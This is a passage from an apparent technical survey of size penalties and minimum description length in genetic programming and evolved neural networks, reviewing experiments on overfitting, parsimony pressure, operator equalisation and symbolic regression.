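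With four yes-or-no features and two classes, a simple version of this code uses 3 bits for a fork and 2 for a leaf, so replacing a leaf with a fork and two leaves adds 5 bits. Suppose the leaf holds 50 examples, 5 of them exceptions. Recording the number of exceptions takes about 5.7 bits and identifying them takes 21, for a total of 26.7. If the new fork separates the exceptions perfectly, recording that the two new leaves have none takes only 8.1 bits. The fork adds 5 bits to the tree but saves 18.6 on the exceptions. If the leaf had only one exception, the same change would save 4.7 bits, less than the 5 it adds, so the smaller tree would have the better fitness despite its error.

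Iba and colleagues also applied description length to formula fitting, in a system called STROGANOFF. Each internal node of its trees combines two inputs in a small polynomial, and the system calculates the polynomial's coefficients by regression instead of leaving them to mutation. Iba and colleagues report that their approach generalized better than the usual neural networks on pattern recognition problems. Because the comparison is between whole systems, we can't tell from it how much the fitness function contributed.

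Regression gives these trees an advantage that ordinary evolved programs lack. A polynomial can reproduce either of its inputs by giving the other no weight, so a tree fits the training data at least as well as the subtrees it combines. A note in Langdon's online bibliography of genetic programming raises the question of whether this advantage mattered more than description length.

Description length is easier to use when each added node reduces the error a little, because the fitness function only has to balance that reduction against the added bits. Half of a sorting loop may sort nothing, so it adds bits without reducing the error, and selection may eliminate it before the loop is complete. In *System identification approach to genetic programming*, Iba, Sato and de Garis (1994) applied the method to Boolean concepts, where an error count is again easy to express in bits.

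### A size weight that adapts

Byoung-Tak Zhang and Heinz Mühlenbein let the price of size change during the run. In *Balancing Accuracy and Parsimony in Genetic Programming* (1995), they evolved neural networks written as trees and minimized

E + α × C,

where E is the training error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and C is the program's size. With N training examples and a target error ε, the weight is

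α = E_best / (N² × Ĉ) while E_best is above ε, and

α = 1 / (N² × E_best × Ĉ) once E_best has reached ε.

E_best is the error of the best program in the previous generation. Ĉ is the predicted size of the best program in the current generation, extrapolated from recent growth.

With 100 examples, a predicted size of 50 nodes and a target error of 0.05, a 50-node program receives a penalty of 0.00002 when the best error is 0.20. One misclassified example adds 0.01, so size does little more than break ties. When the best error is 0.04, the penalty rises to 0.0025, a quarter of the amount added by one misclassified example. At a best error of 0.01, the two are equal. Programs can therefore grow freely while accuracy is still low and come under pressure to shrink once it is high. Zhang and Mühlenbein tested the method on benchmark tasks and a medical diagnosis problem, and found that it produced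 small networks without preventing evolution from reaching the desired training accuracy.

On noisy data, the effect of the penalty depends heavily on the target error ε. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a correct program has an error of about 0.05. With a target of 0.02, the penalty remains negligible until evolution has begun to fit the wrong labels. With a target of 0.10, the pressure to shrink starts while there is still something to learn. Measuring both program size and errors in bits requires no target, because a program that predicts random errors will rarely be shorter than a list of them.

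### A counting task in bits

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) describe Zhang and Mühlenbein's size measure as essentially the same as their own. Lan's group evolved recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. One of their tasks uses the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. After each symbol, the network assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next, and encoding a symbol with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits.

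After each a in the training strings, another a comes with probability 0.7 and the first b with probability 0.3. No network can predict when the a's will stop, so encoding their number takes at least 2.94 bits per string on average. A network that has counted the a's needs no more bits after the first b because it can predict the rest of the string, while one that can't count needs at least another 2.94 bits on average because it can't predict when the b's will end.

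*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) encodes a correct network for this task in 139 bits. Suppose a network without a counter takes 80 bits. The counter then adds 59 bits to the network but shortens the encoding of the data by an expected 2.94 bits per string, so the expected total is shorter with the counter from the 21st string on. Over 500 strings, the expected totals are 1,608 bits with the counter and 3,018 without it.

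Description length also includes the bits needed to encode the network's weights. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign. They encode the numerator and denominator each as binary digits, a separator, and a prefix that gives the number of digits. The weight 3/10 takes 15 bits by this code, and 3,001/10,000 takes 55. The two weights add the same amount to a node count, and nearly the same amount to a penalty on the size of the weights. Under description length, the more precise weight is justified only if it shortens the encoded data by at least 40 bits. If the weight sets the probability that the a's stop, and the true probability is 0.3, adjusting the weight to match the exact frequency in 500 strings saves less than one bit on average.

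Description length differs from a node count mainly because it includes the information in constants. A constant can hold as much information as a large piece of structure. In principle, the digits of a single weight could store a whole training set, yet that weight would add almost nothing to a node count. The experimenter still decides how many bits to assign to each component. Lan and colleagues assign 0 bits to a linear unit, 4 to a sigmoid (a smooth curve from 0 to 1) and 8 to a sharp step.

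### Networks evolved to minimize description length

Lan and colleagues evolved 250 populations of 500 networks each for 25,000 generations. Mutations could change weights and add or remove units and connections. For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the training loss. Some configurations penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1), some penalized the sum of their squares (L2), and some used neither penalty.

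For aⁿbⁿ, the training sets had 100 or 500 strings, with n no higher than 14 or 22. The test strings covered the next thousand values of n. The table gives the percentage of predictable symbols that each network got right. In the last task, adding binary numbers, the networks trained on all pairs up to 10 or up to 20 and were tested on 62,500 new pairs.

| Task | Training examples | Evolved for description length | Best standard network |
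|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 / 500 | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 100 / 500 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100 / 500 | 96.5 / 100 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 100 / 500 | 68.6 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 100 / 500 | 98.9 / 100 | 98.9 / 98.9 |
| Binary addition | 100 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 74.9 / 79.4 |

A network could match the standard networks' 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ while getting the end of every string wrong, because an average test string has more than 500 predictable symbols. The evolved aⁿbⁿ network has one hidden unit, whose value goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. It is small enough that Lan and colleagues could prove it correct for every n, and they did the same for binary addition and several of the other languages.

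With 100 strings, however, the evolved networks did worse than the standard ones on two tasks. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Lan and colleagues attribute this to the search, which failed to find the correct network even though that network, which evolved on 500 strings, would have had a shorter total description on the 100 than the one that evolved on them. The table's scores are also somewhat high for both kinds of network, because Lan and colleagues chose the networks by their test performance. When they chose by training performance, the evolved networks still came out ahead, but the one for aⁿbⁿcⁿ with 500 strings fell from 100% to 97.6%.

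Those comparisons change the search method along with the objective. Lan and colleagues also ran the same evolutionary search on aⁿbⁿ with different objectives, which comes much closer to the experiment one would want:

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Training cost (bits per symbol) | Test cost (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | infinite |
| Fit and L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
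| Fit and L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | infinite |
| Description length | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

An infinite cost means that the network gave zero probability to a symbol that then occurred. The network evolved for description length fits the training data worst and the test data best, on which it reaches the theoretical minimum, as reduced overfitting should produce. Lan and colleagues did not include an unpenalized run stopped at the same training cost, so some of the benefit might have come from stopping early.

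The method failed on Dyck-2, a language of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets. Recognizing it takes a stack, a memory that keeps track of which kind of bracket to close next. Lan and colleagues doubled the number of populations and trained on 20,000 strings, so that a better fit to the data could make up for the extra bits needed to describe a larger network. They also built a working stack network by hand. Its total was 147,804 bits, which was shorter than the best that evolution found, at 148,497. They suggest that a stack may only be useful once it is complete, in which case evolution has no series of small improvements to follow. Evolving a sorting loop presents the same difficulty, because half a loop isn't useful either.

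### Why the exact solution loses under standard losses

If gradient descent doesn't find an exact counter, the problem could be the search or the objective. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) examined the objective in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built a correct aⁿbⁿ LSTM by hand and checked whether it scores better than trained LSTMs on the usual losses. An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network whose gates control what its memory keeps, adds and outputs.

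They trained LSTMs in 3,360 configurations, varying the penalty, the amount of data and the use of early stopping, among other things. The best configuration used 1,000 strings, 50 of them for validation, and no L1 or L2 penalty. The longest training string had n = 21 and the longest validation string had n = 71. The resulting network was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73 on, it accepted strings with one b too few. Its accuracy on all n up to 1,500 was 77.3%, compared with 100% for the hand-built network.

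The standard losses still don't favor the hand-built network. Without a penalty, its training loss is 0.358, the same as the best trained network's, and a network trained without early stopping reached 0.357. Because the training strings are only a sample, a network can fit them better by matching their accidental frequencies than by using the true probabilities.

L1 and L2 penalties on the weights make the ranking much worse. A gate multiplies the stored count at every step, so a gate at 0.99 instead of 1 leaves only about 37% of the count after 100 steps. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to hold its gates fully open, and both penalties grow with the size of those weights. At the weakest L2 setting, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,000, compared with 42 near the best trained one. Description length reverses the order, with about 3,920 for the hand-built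 network and 5,880 for the trained one, because 127 takes few bits to encode despite its size.

Lan and colleagues also moved the weights in random directions and found that, in the area they plotted, the hand-built network was the minimum for description length but not for L1 or L2. I would expect a similar result for almost any network with round weights, because a random step turns whole numbers into long fractions and adds many bits, whatever it does to accuracy. The gap between 3,920 and 5,880 is weak evidence for a similar reason, since gradient descent did not favor short fractions and rounding the trained weights more coarsely might have narrowed the gap. The evidence against L1 and L2 is stronger, because both score the correct network worse than a network that fails.

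### Description length against L1 and L2

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages, including Dyck-2, nested addition formulas and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each evolutionary run used 500 training strings and started from a population that already contained a correct network. The runs therefore test whether evolution keeps a correct solution under a given objective, which is easier than finding one. The next table shows the percentage by which the encoded length of the test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum when evolution could change both structure and weights.

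| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 (one kind of bracket) | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Addition formulas | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Even the unpenalized runs capped network length at three times that of the correct network. On aⁿbⁿ, the unpenalized network encoded the training data in 1,488 bits, and the one evolved for description length encoded it in 1,529. The unpenalized network saved 41 bits on the data, but the network itself took 430 bits to describe instead of 139.

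When Abudy and colleagues fixed the network structure and evolved only the weights, the differences nearly vanished on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ but remained large on Dyck-2 and toy English. In a third experiment, they started gradient descent from correct networks for the three simplest languages. Test loss rose slightly without a penalty and generally rose more with an L1 or L2 penalty.

The strength of the L1 and L2 penalties may explain part of these results. In the evolutionary runs with free structure, the L1 and L2 networks fitted the training strings for all six languages more closely than the correct network did, so the penalties were too weak to prevent overfitting. Under gradient descent, with the coefficient set to 1, the L1 and L2 networks mostly fitted the training strings worse than the correct network did, which suggests that the penalties were too strong. A coefficient tuned on validation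 data might have worked better than either setting.

Abudy and colleagues conclude that only description length reliably leads from a correct network to one at least as good, but their figures for Dyck-2 and toy English don't quite fit this. On Dyck-2, evolution replaced the correct 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose test loss was 2% higher. Even the shortest correct network from the runs with fixed structure took 490 bits, 163 more than the evolved one. The correct network would encode each test string in only about 0.05 fewer bits, so it would take more than 3,000 strings to offset the extra length. The training set had 500, too few for description length to favor a correct one.

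The test strings also differ from those in the earlier work. For aⁿbⁿ, n runs to about a thousand beyond its largest training value, but each string is weighted by its probability, and strings with n above 22 have a combined probability of only about 0.04%. The Dyck test strings have at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200. The percentages therefore mostly measure how well a network matches the probabilities of short strings, and are weaker evidence of whether it would count correctly on long ones.

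All these languages come from grammars with a few rules, so a short correct network probably existed. Abudy and colleagues also gave the search the special functions that their correct networks used, such as the remainder after division by 3 for the Dyck-2 stack. Without that function, a stack might need many more units, and minimizing description length could favor a different network. Medical records and credit applications, like those in Webb's experiments, may not have a short exact rule or a suitable list of functions.

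The search takes a lot of computation even at this scale. Each evolutionary run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer. Gradient descent can't minimize description length directly, because the number of bits jumps as a weight moves from one fraction to the next. It could minimize a smooth approximation instead, but L1 and L2 wrongly treat small weights as simple, and the approximation would have to avoid this.

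## Size penalties on standard classification data

Other researchers tested size penalties on medical and credit records like those Webb used. In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure* (2006), Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues cite promising results from Iba's group, Zhang and Mühlenbein, and Rosca, who used parsimony pressure to improve generalization. They also cite *Data Mining using Genetic Programming* (1999), in which Michael Cavaretta and Kumar Chellapilla reported that a bias towards low complexity increased generalization error in some circumstances. Gagné and colleagues then ran their own comparison on public data.

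### Six data sets and a tie-breaking rule

The experiments used six two-class problems from the University of California, Irvine repository, which researchers widely use to compare learning methods. Each data set was split into ten equal parts. Each run evolved a classifier on nine parts and tested it on the tenth. Ten runs for each held-out part gave 100 runs per configuration. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 100 generations, and each parent won a tournament between two programs.

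The baseline scored programs by their error rate on the training data. A second configuration added lexicographic parsimony pressure, so the smaller program won a tournament when both made the same number of errors. The other two configurations repeated these with a validation set.

The table shows what changed when Gagné and colleagues added the size rule to the baseline. The average sizes cover all the programs in a run and are estimated by dividing the reported computing effort by the number of programs and training cases.

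| Data set | Cases | Average size (nodes) | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 78 → 17 | 1.7 → 2.1 | 3.4 → 3.5 |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,473 | 84 → 76 | 26.3 → 27.0 | 31.2 → 31.7 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 83 → 64 | 22.7 → 22.6 | 29.3 → 29.1 |
| Ionosphere radar | 351 | 89 → 60 | 4.1 → 4.2 | 10.5 → 10.1 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 79 → 56 | 19.9 → 20.1 | 25.2 → 24.7 |
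| Spam e-mail | 4,601 | 83 → 69 | 12.8 → 13.3 | 13.6 → 14.2 |

The final program from a run can be much larger than the average one. The final programs shrank from 83.4 to 22.0 nodes on the breast cancer data and from 175.3 to 141.8 nodes on the credit data.

Test error fell slightly on three data sets and rose slightly on three, and the six changes average almost exactly zero. None of the changes is statistically significant at the 95% level, given how much the results varied between runs. Only the diabetes and radar results combine lower test error with slightly higher training error, which is the pattern that reduced overfitting should produce.

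A modest effect could still have gone unnoticed. The 95% margin of error for the change is about ±1.1 percentage points on the credit data and about ±0.6 on the breast cancer data. Most of Webb's gains from enlarging decision trees were about this size. The margins are also calculated as if the 100 runs were independent, although the runs reuse the same ten parts of the data.

Another reason the credit data are a poor test is that the evolved programs hardly improve on a program that approves everyone. Such a program has an error of 30%, since 70% of the applicants were approved. The evolved programs have an error of about 29%, with or without the size rule.

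### How much pressure the rule applied

Lexicographic pressure acts only when programs tie, and some of these data sets produce many more ties than others. The final baseline programs misclassified an average of about 11 of 629 training cases on the breast cancer data, so good programs there differ by only a few errors and must often tie. The average was about 350 of 1,326 on the contraceptive data and about 530 of 4,141 on the spam data, so error counts on those two can spread over a much wider range.

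The rule cut average program size by 78% on the breast cancer data, but by only 10% on the contraceptive data and 17% on the spam data. Test error rose most on the last two, where the programs shrank least, which is another reason to attribute those increases to chance.

Only the breast cancer runs therefore test a large reduction in size, and the baseline programs there overfit little, with test error 1.7 points above training error. The gap was 4.9 to 6.6 points on the contraceptive, credit, radar and diabetes data, where a size penalty had more room to help, but the rule reduced average size by at most a third on those datasets. The experiment does not show how a strong size penalty would affect generalization on data that evolved programs badly overfit.

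In the breast cancer runs, lexicographic pressure also raised training error from 1.7% to 2.1%, far more than chance would explain. The rule never prefers a less accurate program to a more accurate one, so it must have made better programs harder for evolution to find. It may have removed ineffective code that would have protected good programs from crossover, or left the population with too little variety, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

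The baseline also favored small programs to some extent, because when several programs in a run shared the lowest training error, Gagné and colleagues kept the smallest. This tie-break doesn't affect which programs become parents, but it may have made the final baseline programs smaller than an arbitrary choice among the best would have. Comparing final sizes could therefore understate how much the rule reduces growth.

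Gagné and colleagues compare the sizes of the programs as evolved, including any ineffective code, so we can't tell how much of the baseline programs was ineffective. An 83-node classifier and a 22-node one might compute equally simple functions.

### What one node can hold

Node count is an especially loose measure of complexity in this system because its programs work on whole lists of numbers. The symbol X stands for all the features of the case to be classified. If a program outputs a list, the system sums the entries and assigns the case to one class if the total is zero or more, and to the other if it is negative. The single-node program X therefore classifies cases using every feature.

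Another symbol, E, inserts a copy of a randomly chosen training case as a constant. A case in the spam data has 57 features, so this single node contains 57 numbers but adds no more to the program's size than a plus sign. A program can compute the distance between a new case and a stored one in four nodes, by subtracting E from X and taking the length of the result.

A very short program can therefore store an entire training case. Description length would include at least the bits needed to identify which case E copies, and might have ranked these programs differently.

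### The comparison with a validation set

In the two configurations with a validation set, Gagné and colleagues reserved a third of the training data for choosing the final program. In each generation, they tested the programs that no other program dominated on error and size on the reserved cases. They chose the program with the lowest error on those cases as the final program, breaking ties in favor of the smaller one.

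Under this procedure, programs evolve on about 60% of the data instead of 90%. The final choice can also favor a small program with a few more training errors, or one from early in the run, much as early stopping would. With a validation set alone, the final programs shrank from 83.4 nodes to 34.2 on the breast cancer data and from 175.3 to 78.2 on the credit data, although size played no part in the choice of parents.

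Test error was higher than the baseline's on four data sets, equal on the diabetes data and 0.1 points lower on the breast cancer data. The largest increase, 1.3 points on the contraceptive data, is close to the threshold of statistical significance. The loss of training data could explain this increase, and could also hide a benefit from choosing the final program more carefully.

On the radar data, the programs chosen using the validation set had an error of 7.5% on that set but 11.3% on the test cases. Gagné and colleagues suspect they still tried too many programs on the validation set, so some did well there by chance. Domingos explains overfitting by how many candidates a search has tried, and his explanation applies here to the final choice of program as well as to evolution.

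Comparing the two validation configurations avoids most of these complications because both use the same amount of data and choose the final program in the same way. They differ only in whether size breaks ties between potential parents. The next table shows the effect of adding this size rule, with computation measured in billions of nodes evaluated per run.

| Data set | Computation | Test error (%) |
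|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.08 → 0.72 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| Contraceptive choice | 8.43 → 6.17 | 32.5 → 32.1 |
| German credit | 5.13 → 3.79 | 29.5 → 29.6 |
| Ionosphere radar | 2.08 → 1.10 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| Pima diabetes | 4.25 → 2.45 | 25.2 → 25.1 |
| Spam e-mail | 21.7 → 18.7 | 13.9 → 13.9 |

No test error changed by more than 0.4 points, but the final programs were much smaller. They shrank from 94.2 nodes to 41.6 on the radar data, from 60.4 to 28.0 on the diabetes data, and from 34.2 to 6.5 on the breast cancer data. This agrees with the comparison that used no validation set. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that a mild size rule makes programs smaller on such data without making them much more or less accurate.

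### Computing effort and variance

The clearest benefit is reduced computation. Without a validation set, the size rule reduced computation by 78% on the breast cancer data and by 10% to 33% on the other datasets. Using both the size rule and a validation set reduced it by 45% to 85% compared with the baseline, partly because each program was scored on a third fewer cases.

Gagné and colleagues also report that both methods gave more consistent test results than the baseline. The middle half of the test errors covered a narrower range on four data sets and a similar or slightly wider range on the other two. They value this consistency because a reliable method is often more useful than one that occasionally finds a slightly better program.

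The evidence that these methods make test error less variable is weak. When both methods were used together, the standard deviation of test error fell from 3.8 points to 3.2 on the credit data and from 2.3 to 2.1 on the breast cancer data. Neither change is significant by a standard test for differences in variance, and the size rule alone did not change either figure.

Test error is also a noisy measure of how consistent evolution is. Each breast cancer test set has about 70 cases, so one mistake changes the error rate by about 1.4 points. Even if every run produced a classifier with a true error of exactly 3.4%, random variation in the test cases would give a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The baseline's standard deviation was 2.3 points, so evolution could have become much more consistent without noticeably changing that figure.

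### A rule that can discard the better program

Tarpeian selection penalizes size more heavily than a tie-breaker does, since it gives a random share of the longer-than-average programs zero fitness before running them. According to Dabhi and Chaudhary, it has an advantage over other methods because the user needn't know in advance how large a solution should be and the skipped programs need no evaluation. For example, if half the programs have 20 nodes, half have 60, and the share is 30%, the rule skips 15% of the programs but saves 22.5% of the computation, because all the skipped programs are long.

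Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that the method becomes too aggressive when the share is large. It can then keep a run from finding an accurate program that has to be long. When the long programs mostly fit noise, the same rule could improve generalization.

Sébastien Mahler, Denis Robilliard and Cyril Fonlupt looked for such effects in *Tarpeian Bloat Control and Generalization Accuracy*, on formula fitting instead of classification. The rule made programs smaller, but generalization improved on some problems and got worse on others. Mahler and colleagues therefore advise against using the rule blindly, but think careful tuning may help in some cases.

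Tuning the strength of a size penalty makes it safer to use but changes what a good result would show. If experimenters try several strengths on validation data, including zero, they can turn the penalty off wherever it does harm. An average improvement after such tuning would show that smaller programs generalize better on some problems. It would not justify applying the penalty to a new problem without checking, as a general belief in Occam's razor would.

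## Small formulas that still overfit: symbolic regression

In ordinary regression, the user chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer only adjusts the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. This makes it a hard test for size penalties, because even a short formula can match every training point and still be far off between two of them.

### Two formulas for a straight line

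Suppose the right answer is y = x, and the fitness cases are again the 21 values of x from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. A run has produced two candidates:

x + sin(31.416x) and (x + x + x + x + x)/5.

The first formula has 6 nodes and the second has 11. Because 31.416 is almost 10π, the sine is practically zero at every multiple of 0.1, so both formulas match all 21 cases. But at x = 0.05, the first returns 1.05, while the second returns the correct value, 0.05. With a size penalty, the first would score better than the second. The one-node formula x would score better than either, but it could be selected only if evolution had found it.

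Division can cause larger errors. The seven-node formula x + 0.001/(x − 0.55) stays within 0.02 of the right answer at every fitness case, but returns about 10.55 at x = 0.5501.

Azad and Ryan (2011), in *Variance based Selection to Improve Test Set Performance in Genetic Programming*, similarly point out that sin(x) is shorter than x + x + x + x but has a more complicated curve. Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, add that sin(9x) fluctuates much more than sin(2x), although the two formulas are the same size.

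### Removing bloat without removing overfitting

Operator equalisation controls how program sizes are distributed in the population. Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli introduced it in 2008, in response to the theory that bloat arises because crossover keeps producing tiny, unfit programs. The method sorts programs into bins by size and limits how many each bin may hold. In the self-adjusting version that Silva (2011) describes in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, the limit for a bin is

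N × (mean fitness in the bin) / (sum of the mean fitnesses of all bins),

where N is the population size and higher fitness is better. If three bins have mean fitnesses of 1, 2 and 2, a population of 500 allows them 100, 200 and 200 programs. A new program enters its bin if there is room. A full bin accepts it only if it is fitter than every program already there. A program too large for any existing bin enters only if it is the best the run has found. The method therefore tolerates growth that improves fitness and blocks most of the rest.

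Silva and Vanneschi (2009), in *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting*, tested two versions of operator equalisation on predicting human oral bioavailability, the percentage of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream. The dataset lists 241 molecular properties for each of 260 drugs, and each run trained on a random 70% of the drugs and tested on the rest. Both versions eliminated bloat and produced smaller programs than standard genetic programming, without making generalization worse. A companion study on drug toxicity, *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming* (2009), states that overfitting remained a problem after the bloat had gone, and argues that bloat and overfitting are independent.

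Silva's later experiments on the bioavailability data compare 16 methods, each with a population of 500, 50 generations and only the four arithmetic operations. (The paper reports 30 runs per method in one place and 20 in another.) Operator equalisation controlled program growth far better than the other methods, but the final test errors did not differ significantly. The plot of final training errors covers 20 to 35 percentage points, while the plot of test errors covers 20 to 80 and still omits many outliers.

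Silva also found that the bins had nearly equal limits, because a few extremely unfit programs made all the other fitness values look alike. The method controlled bloat mainly by continuing to search among short programs. A variant with exactly equal limits fitted the training data significantly better than every other method, but its final test error was no better. Earlier in the run, before overfitting began, its test error had been lower than the others', so stopping sooner might have helped even though controlling size did not.

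The number of inputs helps explain how such small formulas can overfit. With 241 variables and four operations, there are about a trillion ways to write a seven-node formula, but a training set has only 182 drugs. On a yes-or-no task with that many examples, the square-root version of the Occam bound would allow a margin of 29 percentage points for these formulas. Many of the formulas are equivalent, but there are enough distinct ones that some will match the training drugs by chance.

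These findings show that removing bloat does not always remove overfitting. Calling the two "independent" is still a strong claim, because size could have some effect on other data.

### Measuring the two separately

*Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming* (Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva, 2010) proposes a numerical measure of each property in its title. The measure of bloat divides the relative growth in average program size by the relative fall in average error. If average size rises from 20 nodes to 100 while average error falls from 50 to 30, size has grown by 400% and error has fallen by 40%, so bloat is 10.

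Their overfitting measure uses the best program on the training data in each generation. It equals that program's test error minus its training error, less the same gap at the generation with the lowest test error so far. For example, if the gap was 4 at that generation and is now 12, overfitting is 8. The value returns to zero whenever test error reaches a new low.

Functional complexity is meant to capture how much a program's output curve bends. The calculation sorts the training cases by one input, joins neighbouring outputs with straight lines, and measures how much the slope changes from one line to the next. It repeats this for every input and averages the results.

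Vanneschi and colleagues applied the measures to one artificial function of two variables and two real problems with many variables. *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (Gonçalves, 2016) describes the relation between functional complexity, training fitness and overfitting as unclear. Sambo and colleagues likewise say that overfitting did not necessarily decrease when functional complexity did.

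One reason may be that the measure works poorly with several inputs. For example, the formula x₁ + x₂ describes a flat plane. For three cases at (1, 5), (2, 0) and (3, 5), sorted by x₁, its outputs are 6, 2 and 8, so the slope changes from −4 to +6. The formula looks jagged because x₂ also changes between neighbouring cases. With 241 inputs, this effect could hide any real bending.

*Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (Magessi, 2024) reports a later, more favorable result. Making slope-based complexity a second objective during evolution reduced overfitting on eight data sets, compared with standard genetic programming. However, Magessi measures overfitting as test error minus training error, which can shrink because a formula fits the training data worse, even if it predicts new cases no better.

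### Penalties on behaviour

In 2009 Ekaterina Vladislavleva, Guido Smits and Dick den Hertog proposed the order of nonlinearity, which is roughly the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates a formula to a chosen precision. They compute it node by node, from the range of values that reaches each node. This measure ranks the two straight-line formulas correctly. The longer one has order 1, while the sine in the shorter one passes through ten full waves, so a polynomial needs a degree of about 20 or more to approximate it.

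According to Gonçalves, they compared two versions of the system, one minimizing error and the order of nonlinearity, the other minimizing error and a measure of size. The size measure adds up the node counts of all subtrees, so it penalizes deep trees more than a plain node count does. For example, x + x + x + x scores 17 as (x + x) + (x + x) but 19 as ((x + x) + x) + x.

The test problems were eight artificial functions and one real data set from gas chromatography. Penalizing nonlinearity gave significantly lower test error than penalizing size on all nine, but the resulting formulas were bulky and hard to interpret. A third version alternated between the two penalties each generation. It produced much smaller formulas and still beat the size penalty on all nine problems, though it did worse than the nonlinearity penalty on eight.

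This is the clearest evidence that penalizing behaviour can work better than penalizing size. However, the test favored the behaviour penalty, because the artificial problems used noise-free test data and included points outside the training range, where a smooth formula has the greatest advantage.

Azad and Ryan used a cheaper measure, the variance of a formula's outputs. Their tournaments first check whether one formula dominates the other on error and variance. If neither does, formula A can still win when

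error(A) + variance(A) < √(error(B)² + variance(B)²).

Suppose A has an error of 0.3 and a variance of 0.5, while B has an error of 0.2 and a variance of 0.9. The left side is 0.80 and the right side is 0.92, so A wins despite its larger error. Azad and Ryan also tested the same scheme with node count in place of variance. Each method had 500 runs, all with the same budget of evaluated nodes.

| Problem | Inputs | Cases | Better on test data |
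|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical process | 57 | 1,066 | Variance |
| Drug toxicity | 626 | 234 | Variance |
| Drug bioavailability | 241 | 359 | Variance for most of the run, close at the end |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 1,030 | Size |

The variance rule also beat standard genetic programming on the first three problems, with formulas of about the same size. On concrete, it had higher error on both training and test data, which suggests it restricted the formulas too much. The size rule beat standard genetic programming on only one of the four problems, although it made formulas much smaller on every problem except toxicity.

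The toxicity exception probably comes from the units. The scores there correspond to a mean squared error of 4 to 5 million, so if the rule adds nodes to the raw error, a difference of 100 nodes hardly matters. The toxicity comparison would then be weak evidence about penalizing size. All three methods also used lexicographic parsimony pressure, so even the "standard" runs mildly favored smaller programs.

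Variance can miss overfitting too. Azad and Ryan calculated it on the training cases, where x + sin(31.416x) has the same outputs as x and therefore the same variance. They point out that one can also calculate variance at inputs whose right answers are unknown. Over points spread evenly between −1 and 1, it would be about 0.33 for x and 0.77 for the formula with the sine.

Sambo and colleagues penalize the time a computer needs to evaluate a formula, which depends on both its size and its operations. The computer evaluates many formulas at once, and each joins the breeding population as soon as its evaluation finishes. A fast formula can therefore become a parent before a slower one of similar accuracy. On six problems, this method produced significantly more accurate formulas than either standard genetic programming or a version with strong size control. The size-controlled formulas were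 simpler but less accurate on test data.

The race improved training accuracy too, so much of its advantage may come from better search rather than less overfitting. Sambo and colleagues partly separated the effect of the measure from that of the race by applying four size-control methods to evaluation time instead of size. Controlling time still worked better than controlling size. However, evaluation time can't be used to tell sin(9x) from sin(2x), because both need the same operations.

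Two other approaches borrow more directly from statistics. Ni and Rockett combined formula size with Tikhonov regularization, a standard penalty that favors smooth responses, because a low value on one measure doesn't ensure a low value on the other. Sambo and colleagues report that this improved generalization. Chen, Zhang and Xue used structural risk minimization, which penalizes a high VC dimension. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that this greatly improved generalization and produced smaller formulas. Chen's group compared it only with choosing the formula that best fits the training data, so the result doesn't show whether a plain size penalty would have done as well. The method also takes a lot of computation.

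### Problems where a size penalty helped

Becker and Seshadri (2003) evolved trading rules for the S&P 500 on data from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on data from 1991 to 2002. Gonçalves reports that adding a complexity penalty to the fitness function improved results on the test data. Share prices are noisy, so a long rule can fit many chance patterns. But Becker and Seshadri used only one market and one split of the data, and they limit their conclusion to that domain.

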